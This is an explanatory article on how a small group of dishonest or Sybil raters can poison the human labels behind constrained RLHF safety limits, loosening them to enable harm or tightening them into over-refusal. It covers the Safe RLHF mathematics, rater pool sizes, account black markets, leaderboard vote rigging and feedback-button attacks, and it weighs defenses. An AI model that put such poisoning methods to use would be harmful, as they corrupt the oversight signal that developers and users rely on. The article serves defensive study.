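# How a few raters can shift an AI model's safety constraint, and how to defend against it

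## How human ratings become a safety constraint

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments. People called raters choose which of two responses they prefer, developers fit a scoring model to those choices, and the AI model then learns to produce responses that score well. Constrained RLHF uses two scoring models. A reward model predicts how helpful a response is, and a cost model predicts how harmful it is. Training maximizes the reward while keeping the cost below a limit, and this requirement is the safety constraint. The constraint depends on human judgments, so a person who corrupts those judgments can shift it. Researchers call this attack data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data to change what a model learns.

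Suppose a company pays 1,000 raters to compare a chatbot's answers for helpfulness, and asks only 50 of them to judge harm as well. Ten of the 50 agree to mark advice on using stolen credit cards as harmless. They are 1% of all the raters, too few to have much effect on what the chatbot learns about helpfulness, but they are a fifth of those judging harm, and the limit they help set applies to every answer the chatbot gives to any user. Not all developers divide the work this way. In the experiment that introduced the method, the same group of about 70 raters judged both helpfulness and harm.

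### From preference pairs to a reward model

The raw material of RLHF is the preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, with a judgment of which is better or, for harm, which is more harmful. To turn pairs into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score R and makes the probability of a preference depend on the gap between two scores:

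P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater has a 50% probability of choosing either one. A one-point lead raises the probability of choosing the higher-scoring response to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Fitting a reward model means adjusting its scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The AI model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty if the AI model drifts too far from its starting version.

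The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show which of two responses is more harmful, but not whether either is harmful in absolute terms. This isn't a problem for a reward model, because the model is trained only to get more reward, but a limit on harm needs a zero point.

### Safe RLHF step by step

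Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), at Peking University, introduced constrained RLHF for language models in *Safe RLHF*. In ordinary RLHF, raters pick one overall winner, so each rater must privately weigh helpfulness against safety, and raters weigh them differently. For example, if someone asks a model how to become a serial killer, a refusal is safe but unhelpful, while a complete, well-organized answer is helpful but dangerous. The team therefore collected separate judgments of the two qualities. Raters agreed 61.65% of the time on a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The gain was modest, and two raters still disagreed on safety about a third of the time, even though nobody was trying to cheat.

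Raters first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse, and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt by helpfulness and, independently, by harm. Each prompt had three to six responses, which makes 3 to 15 preference pairs.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model, C. Take a pair in which the rater ranked response w as more harmful than response l. Its contribution to the loss, the quantity that fitting makes as small as possible, is

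−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w · C(w)) − log σ(s_l · C(l))

where s is +1 for a response with a harmful label and −1 for one with a safe label. The first term is the Bradley-Terry ranking term, which shrinks as the more harmful response's score climbs above the other's. The remaining two are classification terms. They pull harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues point out that the classification terms are equivalent to Bradley-Terry comparisons with a hypothetical response that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has a cost of zero. Labeling a response harmful ranks its cost above that of the borderline response, with probability σ(C(w) − 0), and labeling it safe ranks its cost below. Nobody has to write the borderline response. It supplies the fixed point that rankings lack, and the raters' safety labels determine where that point falls.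 If a rater changes one label from harmful to safe, s changes sign and training pushes that response's cost down instead of up.

With a zero in place, the obvious constraint is that every response to every prompt should have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so the team settled for a constraint on the average:

average cost + d ≤ 0

Because the constraint applies to the average, many mild responses can offset a few quite harmful ones. The margin d partly compensates for this. The team set d to 0 in the first round of training and to 3 in the next two. The cost model estimates that a response scoring exactly −3 has about a 5% chance of being labeled harmful.

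This form also shows how biased labels would affect training. If false labels lowered every cost score by one point, training with d = 3 would allow exactly what training with d = 2 allows with scores from honest labels. Shifting every score has the same effect as changing d, but only a change to d shows up in the training settings.

To solve the constrained problem, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into a single objective:

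minimize over the model, and maximize over λ ≥ 0: −(average reward) + λ · (average cost + d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the weight that training puts on the constraint, and it changes as training goes on. After each update of the model, the algorithm adjusts λ by the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α · λ_old · (average cost + d)

with α setting the speed and a moving average of recent scores standing in for the average cost. While the model is over the limit, the bracket is positive, λ grows, and harm weighs more heavily in the next update. Once the model is within the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness takes over again. At the optimum λ has a second meaning: it is the reward gained per unit of loosening, if somebody were to relax the limit slightly.

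The moving weight did better than all seven fixed weights the team tried, which were between 0.01 and 100. The extreme fixed weights improved one quality at the other's expense, and the moderate ones (1 and 2) fell short of Safe RLHF on both. The classification terms were also needed, because without an absolute zero the algorithm cannot determine whether the model is over the limit and has no basis for adjusting λ. A plain safety classifier, trained without rankings, reduced harm much less than the cost model did.

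In the main experiment, researchers put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of rating and training. From the second round on, they also attacked the current model by hand to find prompts that still drew harmful responses. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model also became more helpful. On the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, human judges put the final model 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. GPT-4 as a judge also found large gains on both.

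These results are strong for 2023, but the project's own raters supplied the labels behind the 2.45%, so the figure measures how well the model learned those raters' standard of harm. A corrupted pool of raters could have produced a figure that looked just as good.

### What later versions changed

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that a finished model meets its cost limit on prompts outside the training run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee. During training, its algorithm constrains a deliberately pessimistic figure, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then runs the model on prompts held back from training and computes an upper confidence bound on the model's cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a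 model. The developer chooses in advance the maximum chance of passing an unsafe model.

"Unsafe" in that guarantee means unsafe according to the learned cost model. The test accounts for chance variation in the sampled prompts and responses, but not for false ratings that have already skewed the cost model. A model trained on those ratings can pass with high confidence at the wrong limit. Chittepu and colleagues also train the cost model on rankings alone, without the classification terms. The zero point is then a by-product of the fit, so a developer who picks a threshold has to work out how much actual harm it represents.

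In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) instead dropped the ranking term and kept only the labels. They object that the ranking term can push a safe response into the harmful range just because raters compared it with even safer ones. They also argue that the rankings outweigh the labels, since k responses yield k(k−1)/2 comparisons but only k labels. This count is questionable, because the loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it includes both labels for every pair, so a response that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times. The examples are more convincing. The Safe RLHF cost model gave a clearly harmful score to an answer that told a novelist's lock-picking character to call a locksmith, apparently because of the keywords.

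The same paper replaces the moving λ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. A large enough penalty provably keeps the average cost within any chosen tolerance of the limit, and in practice a moderate one was enough. Human judges preferred the resulting models in about 60% of comparisons. An attacker can no longer shift the multiplier through the cost scores, but can still switch the penalty off with labels that bring the average cost under the limit.

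More recent work leaves the AI model's weights unchanged. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sample several complete responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest value of reward − λ · cost. They choose λ beforehand using a small set of prompts. Average cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search finds the value at which average cost just meets the limit. They describe that value as a shadow price for harmfulness. The approach avoids retraining, but Safe RLHF still gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in their comparison.

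A side result from the Peking University group suggests that some evaluators could miss a shift in the safety limit. As λ increased, scores from the group's reward and cost models changed clearly, but scores from GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, barely changed. This is probably because GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness scores were closely correlated, at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the group's models.

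Other researchers have extended the mathematics. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each constraint its own multiplier, so that rater subgroups (parts of the rater pool whose judgments each define one constraint) could each set their own limit. But as late as 2026, new experiments still defined harm using judgments that one modest pool of raters made in 2023. The inference-time experiments use BeaverTails, a dataset of harm ratings from largely the same Peking University team, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its harm signal directly from the Safe RLHF cost model.

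### Limits without a cost model

A few raters can also set a limit when there is no cost model. For example, under a max-min objective, the developer sorts raters into groups and trains the model to better satisfy whichever group is least satisfied, whatever its size, so one small dissatisfied group can limit the whole model's behavior.

The other way is to write the limit down and have an AI model apply it. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), OpenAI researchers replaced most harm ratings with a list of rules, such as that refusals should not be judgmental, and had a language model grade responses against them. The method used only a small amount of human data and reached an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy) of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* describes a method that generates training data from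 written safety specifications, without human-labeled responses, and gives the same specifications to the reward model.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain how OpenAI applied this to GPT-5. Each response to a safety-related prompt receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h · s. A severe violation of the written policy makes s zero, so the reward is zero however helpful the response is. There is no λ to adjust, and no pool of harm raters whose labels determine where zero lies.

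Human reviewers check the results afterwards. The team had three to five reviewers judge each comparison on 2,000 prompts without seeing the policy, and they rated 90% of the GPT-5 responses safe, against 85% for the older o3 model. Academic work now takes a similar approach. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains on an AI safety grader's scores and uses human ratings to measure the grader's error.

A small human-labeled set can still have a large influence in such a scheme, because it is used to validate the grader. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests its models against its published rules of behavior. The suite has 596 prompts, each with a short rubric for an AI grader. For every prompt, people label sample responses as compliant or not, and the team checks that the grader reaches the same verdicts using the rubric. A mismatch triggers a manual review, which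 can find an error in the rubric, the grader or the human label. This review provides real protection, because a false label that contradicts a sound rubric gets checked again. The suite is also used to evaluate models, not to train them directly.

A small group also writes the rules, but its members are employees whose colleagues can see what they wrote. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, anyone in the company can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

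When the public helps write the rules, a few raters can again shift them. In *CoVal*, a research prototype, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 participants write and rate criteria for good responses. In the fuller version of the dataset, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant writes a criterion, only that participant rates it. One person who writes a criterion and rates it 10, the maximum, therefore has as much effect as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5.

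Human harm ratings matter less as a direct training signal than they did in 2023, at least in what OpenAI has published, but they are still in use. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", though the section on these workers does not give their number or the weight of their judgments. The danger is most direct in open research and for any developer who fits a cost model to a rating dataset. Where AI graders apply written rules, an attacker has to target either the rules or the labels used to check the graders.

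### The attacker and its aims

Here, an attacker is a person or organization that submits ratings to change the model's behavior, regardless of what it thinks of the responses. It does not control the training code, the margin d or the prompts. In the simplest case, it controls one rater's judgments and can only flip labels, which means changing judgments without changing the prompts or responses. It may also run several accounts that appear to be different people, which is called a Sybil attack. Finally, it may falsely claim to belong to a group, which helps the attack when the developer gives that group's ratings their own constraint or objective.

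An attacker's influence over a subgroup depends on two quantities. The corruption rate, ε, is the share of all ratings or raters that the attacker controls. The group share, r, is the share of all raters or data that belongs to the subgroup. If all the attacker's accounts are in the subgroup, the attacker controls ε/r of it. In the chatbot example, ε is 1% and r is 5%, so the attacker would control 20% of the subgroup.

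An attacker may want to loosen the safety constraint, for example to get the finished model's help with fraud. They can do this by labeling harmful responses safe, or by ranking them as the less harmful of a pair, perhaps only on one topic. The cost model learns to give such responses lower scores, so the average cost drops below the limit and λ shrinks. Training then starts to reward answers that it would otherwise have suppressed.

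An attacker may instead want to tighten the limit until the model refuses too much. This could benefit a competitor or a campaign that wants the model to stop discussing a subject. The attacker labels safe responses harmful, which raises the cost scores and increases λ until refusal is the easiest way to meet the constraint. Safe RLHF's fixed-weight runs suggest the likely result, as weights of 5 and above made the model more harmless but less helpful. The labeling rule also favors this attacker. A response counts as safe only if it is harmless in all 14 categories, so a false rater can label a safe response harmful by objecting in just one category, but has to be wrong about every category that applies to label a harmful response safe.

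## How few people label safety data, and how false accounts join them

For either kind of attack, the attacker needs accounts among the people who define harm. How many depends on the number of honest raters and how they share the work. Safety datasets often contain hundreds of thousands of labels, but the teams that label them are small.

### How many people do the rating

BeaverTails, the Peking University dataset that researchers were still using in 2026, has 333,963 safety labels. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, describe a team of more than 70 people, or an average of at most about 4,800 labels each. The labels cover 99,734 question-answer pairs, and an average of 3.34 people labeled each pair. In a smaller release of 30,207 pairs, only one person labeled each pair. In the larger release, raters agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 60.91% of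 the time on which of two responses was more harmful.

As in Safe RLHF, raters labeled responses before ranking them. They could see the safety labels while ranking, and they had to rank every safe response above every harmful one. A false label could therefore distort the ranking terms of a cost model as well as its classification terms. As a safeguard, raters could flag any label they thought was wrong, and the researchers would then check it themselves.

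Just over 28 people and an AI model together labeled the 265,000 question-answer pairs in the follow-up dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024). *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, had an average of twelve raters at a time over its six-month project.

Some projects from 2026 use even fewer people. For *AICompanionBench*, which tests how well AI models recognize unsafe conversations with AI companions, one trained rater gave the initial human label to all 2,123 conversations, and six open models also classified them. *XL-SafetyBench* used two raters for each of its ten countries. Ten were co-authors and ten were freelancers from Upwork, an online job market. In *HarmThoughts*, eight people labeled sentences from AI models' written reasoning. The researchers gave some of those labels as examples to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labeled all 56,931 sentences,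 so a mistake in one example could affect many labels. These three datasets are for evaluating models, so a false rater would distort safety measurements before affecting any training.

Larger pools are possible. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, who rated responses in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The task took about 70 minutes at £9 an hour, so paying everyone cost roughly £16,000. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, with 3,603 raters in five countries. But both projects collected people's own opinions, so neither had to teach its raters a list of harm categories, whereas a project that trains every rater has a good reason to keep its team small.

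### The effective number of raters

Even these headcounts can overstate how many people decide, because a few raters often do most of the work. The effective number of raters corrects for this:

effective number = 1 / Σp²

where p is each rater's share of the ratings. If 100 people do equal amounts of work, each p is 0.01, the sum of the squares is 0.01, and the effective number is 100. If one of them does half the work and the other 99 share the rest equally, it is just under 4. The sum Σp² is also the chance that two random ratings came from the same person.

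*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes an early Anthropic experiment in which 324 workers tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. At each turn, they chose the more harmful of two possible responses, and those choices trained a model that scored harmlessness. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the workers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks.

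If the 50 had shared their 80% equally, and the other 274 the remaining 20%, the sum would be 0.8²/50 + 0.2²/274 ≈ 0.0129, for an effective number of 77. Any less even division within the two groups gives a lower number, so 77 is the maximum. The harmlessness model learned only from conversations with one version of the assistant, a little under half of the total, and the workers' shares of those conversations may have been different.

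On average, each of the 50 workers made 1.6% of the attacks, about 22 times as many as each of the other workers. An attacker who captures one account controls 0.3% of the raters, but if the account belongs to one of these prolific workers, the corruption rate ε is about five times as high when measured in ratings.

Labeling was even more concentrated in an earlier Anthropic project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. That share alone puts the effective number at 31 or less, however many others produced the rest, although the pool changed during the project. The researchers decided whom to keep by reading workers' conversations rather than checking their judgments, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They later found that the workers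 agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

Researchers can design a study to avoid this concentration. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), a study of how safety judgments vary between groups, everyone in one pool rated the same 350 conversations, so the effective number of raters equals the headcount. For Community Alignment, the published median and maximum imply that the effective number, counted in conversations, is above 600.

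| Dataset | What people judged | How they divided the work | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Helpfulness and harm | About 20 people gave about 80% of the data | At most 31 |
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Harm | About 50 of 324 people made about 80% of the attacks | At most 77 |
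| *DICES Dataset*, smaller set | Safety | 104 people each rated all 350 conversations | 104 |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | General preferences | 3,603 people, median 26 conversations, maximum 249 | Above 600 |
| Kirk and colleagues | General preferences | 1,500 people, mostly about six conversations each | Above 1,000 |

### What quality checks can catch

The Safe RLHF team checked its raters more closely than most. Dai and colleagues considered the online labor markets Upwork and Amazon Mechanical Turk, but chose a local firm because they wanted legal agreements and face-to-face meetings. Of about 200 candidates, they kept the 70 whose test answers matched the researchers' at least 90% of the time. The firm's reviewers examined each finished batch of labels. The researchers then inspected at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least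 90% of the labels they inspected.

This works well against careless raters, because someone who answers at random makes so many errors that even a small sample will reveal them. It is weaker against someone who is mostly honest but lies about one uncommon topic, because the sample may contain few of the false labels and the threshold allows for some disagreement. The researchers allowed for disagreement because they thought complete agreement was unachievable and that insisting on it could impose their own biases on the raters.

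Some allowance for disagreement is unavoidable, since the 66.53% agreement on safety in Safe RLHF came from raters who had passed this screening. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) measured agreement on 225 prompts that had at least two raters and found a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Those prompts were unusually hard because they came from cases that a strong safety filter had gotten wrong.

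*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that pairs of AI raters gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails samples. Because earlier work had found that humans disagree more than AI raters do, the researchers estimated that a different set of people could have changed 3,000 to 6,000 labels. If this extrapolation is even roughly right, an attacker could flip 300 labels in the smaller release and stay well within the normal variation between honest teams. Those 300 labels could still matter if they all concerned the same topic.

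### One person, many accounts

All of these counts assume that 70 accounts belong to 70 people. Douceur explained in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why an open system can't assume this. Peer-to-peer networks, which he studied, often store a file or repeat a computation on several computers so that one hostile computer can do little damage. This protection fails if several of those computers are really one computer under different names. A dataset that collects three labels per item similarly assumes that the labels come from three different people.

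Douceur distinguished between an entity, the actual participant, and an identity, the name under which it appears. A system that knows its participants only from their messages sees identities. Without a trusted authority, the only direct way to show that two identities are separate entities is to have them do something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time needed for one. He proved four limits on this approach:

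- An entity with ρ times the minimum resources can pass as ρ different identities.
- If the system doesn't test all identities at the same time, one entity can create any number of them, since it can reuse its resources for each test.
- If q existing members can vouch for a new one, then q dishonest members can admit as many false identities as they like.
- If honest members don't coordinate when they run their tests, even the weakest attacker can obtain about n/q identities, where n is the number of honest members.

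If a system that relies on redundancy can tolerate false identities up to a fraction φ of the total, and each attacker can run g of them, it can tolerate attackers only up to a fraction φ/g of participants. For example, a training method that withstands false ratings from 10% of accounts can withstand attackers making up only 2% of participants if each attacker runs five accounts.

The number of accounts an attacker can run in a rating pool is limited by human time. Applicants usually take the qualifying test when it suits them, so one person can take it for several accounts in turn, and passing it does little to show that two accounts have different owners. Raters are also paid, so an attacker recovers some of the cost of each account.

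AI programs also weaken the limit on time, because one person could use them to keep many accounts active. The labels from these accounts would not necessarily look strange. In *HarmThoughts*, Claude's labels were distributed across categories in almost the same way as the human labels. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues were already discouraging participants from using language models to write their survey answers.

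That leaves two ways to limit false accounts. Someone trustworthy can check that each person has only one, or each account can cost enough to make running many expensive. Raising the cost only works if the attacker needs many accounts.

### Why small groups are cheaper to capture

Suppose a group has n honest raters, and an attacker wants its own accounts to make up a share s of the group. It needs to add

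k = s · n / (1 − s)

accounts. The number grows in proportion to n, so a group with one tenth of the raters takes about one tenth of the accounts. In the smaller *DICES Dataset* pool, adding enough accounts to make up 20% of all the raters would have taken 26. Making up 20% of the multiracial group, which had 13 members, would have taken only four. Nobody is known to have attacked this pool, but many studies that compare groups have subgroups of similar size.

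The attacker does need its accounts to count as members, but many projects accept what raters say about themselves. In that study, raters reported their own gender, age and ethnicity after finishing the work. Self-reporting is often the only reasonable option, since a developer can't demand proof of someone's ethnicity or religion. Country of residence is easier to check, but Kirk and colleagues found participants whose details on the recruitment platform were out of date or wrong.

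Small groups are also harder to recruit. The same team ran separate studies for 33 countries, opening one wherever the platform had more than one eligible worker. A developer with a handful of applicants can't be as selective as one with hundreds. In *XL-SafetyBench*, two raters each supplied half of the human judgments for each country. The researchers screened these freelancers with a CV review and a short test, had them work independently, and averaged their rankings so that neither rater's answers counted as the truth. A false rater could still have changed that average substantially.

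Claims of expertise have the same effect on group size but are easier to test, since a developer can ask a supposed chemist about chemistry. A knowledge test doesn't show what a person wants the model to do, though, and an AI program may pass it.

### Accounts for sale

The false raters that journalists have documented are mostly trying to earn money. AlgorithmWatch, in *Scams and Shadow Workers*, describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. Sellers offer accounts from Outlier, CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific in social media groups. Documents indicate that Google and Meta are among Outlier's clients, and Kirk and colleagues found their participants through Prolific. Buyers want work at Western wages, which they could not get with an account registered in their own country.

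Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, according to an extract in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists reported them. Sellers also advertised supposedly verified accounts on WhatsApp and Telegram. The investigation dates from mid-2025 or later, since the extract mentions a $14 billion investment in Scale AI, which owns Outlier. The main companies ban account sales and say they have safeguards.

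People who buy these accounts for the pay may rate carefully, but if an account lists its owner as living in Germany and the buyer lives elsewhere, the buyer's ratings count as German. This biases any rater subgroup defined by country. The market also makes deliberate attacks easier, because an attacker can buy an account that has already passed the checks and perhaps has a long record of good work.

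### Votes and feedback buttons

There is less evidence of people trying to steer a model through ratings, and it comes mainly from simulations and experiments. Researchers have studied public leaderboards the most. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes, and developers benefit from ranking high.

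In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), researchers could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether a response came from a particular model, so hiding the models' names gave little protection. Their simulations suggested that a few thousand false votes could raise or lower a model's rank. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues needed only hundreds of false votes, which they added to about 1.7 million real past votes and which made up less than 0.1% of the total. Only about 1% of new comparisons involve any given model, but a vote between two other models can also affect its rank because Chatbot Arena's scoring system links all the models.

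*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports a less alarming ratio, with all three tested models moving by more than four places when 10% of the votes were false. The difference between the studies shows how much the results depend on the method and on how close the competing scores are. A model's rank can change when its score moves slightly past a neighbor's, so none of these figures measures how many false ratings would shift a safety constraint.

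As of January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking, but a successful attempt might have gone unnoticed.

Feedback buttons connect users to training more directly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) considered a developer that trains its model on users' upvotes and downvotes. The attacker in their experiments was one user who could only write prompts and vote on the responses. This user made the model give false facts, write less secure code and repeat invented financial news, and the changes affected everyone who used the model.

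I would expect a large service to dilute one user's votes among millions.

Whether that is enough depends on how many other people vote on the same subject, and an obscure subject may have no other voters. The attacker also doesn't need a false identity, so verifying users' identities would not prevent the attack.

### Checks at the door

Identity checks are the most direct defense against false accounts. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but someone still has to ensure that each person receives only one certificate. For raters, that authority is usually the platform or the staffing firm. A check at registration doesn't show who logs in a year later, and account sellers exploit this weakness. Repeating the check during work would help, but it would be more intrusive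 for everyone.

Platforms can also look for accounts that share a device, an internet address or a bank account. These checks make each extra account harder to set up, but relatives and housemates can share devices and addresses innocently. Douceur warned that this kind of indirect evidence depends on arrangements the system doesn't control. His example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which would have weakened any system that used an address as proof of identity.

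Another approach is to look for clusters of similar accounts. Most of the relevant research concerns social networks, where early detectors assumed that fake accounts would mainly befriend one another. In *Social Turing Tests*, Wang, Mohanlal and colleagues (2012) cite a study of half a million fake accounts on the Chinese network Renren, which found that the fakes rarely befriended one another. They also had people judge profiles by eye. Experts came close to the best possible results, while paid crowdworkers missed more of the fakes, but both groups almost never judged a genuine profile to be fake.

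Those results are old, and a rating platform would struggle to repeat them. The genuine Renren profiles averaged 302 photos and the fake ones 22, but a rater's account may contain little more than a name and a work history. Published detection rates for identity, device and payment checks on raters are hard to find, so claims about how well these checks work deserve caution.

*DICES Dataset* used a simple behavioral check to exclude 19 of the 123 raters in its smaller set and 13 of the 173 in its larger one. Reasons in the smaller set included working suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label. Nobody knows how many of the 19 were dishonest, or how many dishonest raters stayed. Telling a false rater from an honest one with unusual views requires testing the content of the ratings.

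When a check for false accounts wrongly flags honest workers, they can lose money they need. AlgorithmWatch interviewed an Outlier worker in India for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. The worker had earned roughly $20 to $30 over about three days when the company suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing. It's unclear what triggered the suspension, but even an accurate check can suspend many honest workers. Suppose 20 of 1,000 accounts are false, and a check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. It will catch 18 false accounts and suspend 49 honest workers. Human review and a working appeals process would reduce the harm.

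Developers can also limit what a false account can do by assigning items at random. Suppose three people label each item, the majority decides, and an attacker controls 10% of a large pool. With random assignment, the attacker will hold a majority on only 2.8% of items. If accounts could choose their own items, the attacker could win a majority on up to 15% with the same amount of work, and could pick the topic. Both figures are somewhat higher in practice, because an honest rater will sometimes agree with a false one. In Anthropic's red-team project, the workers chose the topics, wrote the prompts and judged the responses. That freedom helped the researchers find varied attacks, but it would also have let a dishonest worker concentrate on one subject.

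Limiting the number of ratings per person reduces concentration. If the red-team project had kept no more than 100 attacks from each worker, its effective number would have risen from about 77 to about 227, assuming equal work within the two groups. It would also have lost two thirds of its data and much of the work of its most experienced people. To collect the same amount under that limit, it would have needed at least 390 workers, and recruiting more strangers gives false accounts more chances to get in. Because the limit applies to each account, a person with five accounts could still contribute 500 attacks.

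## Why a constraint multiplies a small group's influence

If false accounts get past these checks, their effect depends on how the developer combines the ratings. Take a pool of 1,000 raters in which 50 honest people belong to the subgroup that judges harm and an attacker runs ten accounts, so the corruption rate ε is 1%. If all ten join the subgroup, it has 60 accounts, whereas in the earlier chatbot example the ten dishonest raters were among the 50. The worked examples below are derivations, not measurements of real models, and they assume that all ten accounts act together.

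### From 1% to 17%

Suppose the developer pools all 1,000 raters, asks each whether a response is harmful, and uses the share who say yes. If the ten accounts all change their answers, the share moves by one percentage point, whichever group they claim to belong to.

Now suppose the developer computes the share within the subgroup, and all ten accounts claim to be members. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, worked out how far such a figure can move. They studied classifiers that have to treat groups equally, such as a lending model that must approve the same share of each group. Their attacker controls a random fraction of the data and can replace it with anything, including false group membership. If ε is the attacker's share of all the data and r is the group's share of the original data, their Proposition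 3 limits the change in the group's approval rate to

ε / ((1 − ε)r + ε)

The formula gives the attacker's share of the group's data after the attack. The numerator is the attacker's data, and the denominator is that data plus the group's honest data, which is multiplied by 1 − ε because the attacker replaced some of it. The same algebra applies to the share of raters who call a response harmful.

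With ε = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the limit is 0.01/0.0595, or 16.8%. Counting the raters directly gives 10/60, or 16.7%. The two differ slightly because 50 of the 990 honest raters is a little over 5%. The same ten accounts could move the figure by 2% in a group that includes half of the honest raters, by 4.8% in a group that includes a fifth of them, and by 50% in a group that includes only 1%.

These are worst cases. The proof in Blum and colleagues gives the exact shift, which depends on what the honest members think. If a share h of them call a response harmful and the attacker makes up a share s of the group, false "harmful" votes raise the group's figure by s(1 − h) and false "safe" votes lower it by s · h. When 60% of the honest members object to a response, the attacker can raise the figure by about 7 points or lower it by about 10. The attacker can shift it by the full 16.8 points only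 when the honest members are unanimous, which is also when changing the majority takes the largest shift.

### What the multiplier adds

Computing a figure within a group increases the attacker's influence over the model when that figure gets more weight than the group's size would give it. If the developer weights each group by its size, the subgroup gets 6% of the weight, and the attacker's 16.7% of that is still 1% of the total. If the developer weights two groups equally, the attacker has about 8%. A constraint can increase the attacker's influence much more, because it weights the group's figure by the Lagrange multiplier λ, which doesn't depend on how many people are in the group.

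At the optimum, λ is also the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit loosens. In an example from *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), λ is 2, so loosening the limit by a small amount u improves the best result by about 2u. If the optimum is strictly below the limit, λ is zero and loosening the limit slightly gains nothing.

These results assume well-behaved optimization problems, and neural network training isn't one. *L3Ms* (2024), which uses multipliers to train language models, makes this caveat but still treats the multipliers as a guide to which constraints matter most. In practice, λ is better used as a rough estimate of how much tightening the constraint worsens the objective.

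An error in the constraint carries the same price. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, consider a developer that maximizes the satisfaction of a general population while guaranteeing a protected group a minimum average score. The developer learns each side's scores from that side's own preference pairs. Suppose the general model's scores are wrong by at most e₁ and the group model's by at most e₂. For a given λ, the best value of the combined objective is then wrong by at most

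e₁ + λ · e₂

If λ is 5, an error in the group's model can count five times as much as an equal error in the general model, even if the group supplied only 5% of the ratings.

Reducing error also helps more slowly in the constraint than in the reward. In Latham and Moharrami's bound on lost reward, the general model's term grows with the square of e₁, while the term for the group's model grows in proportion to e₂. Halving both errors therefore cuts the first term to a quarter but the second only to a half. The objective is almost flat near the best policy, so a slightly wrong reward causes little loss there, but a wrong constraint moves the limit that the policy has to meet.

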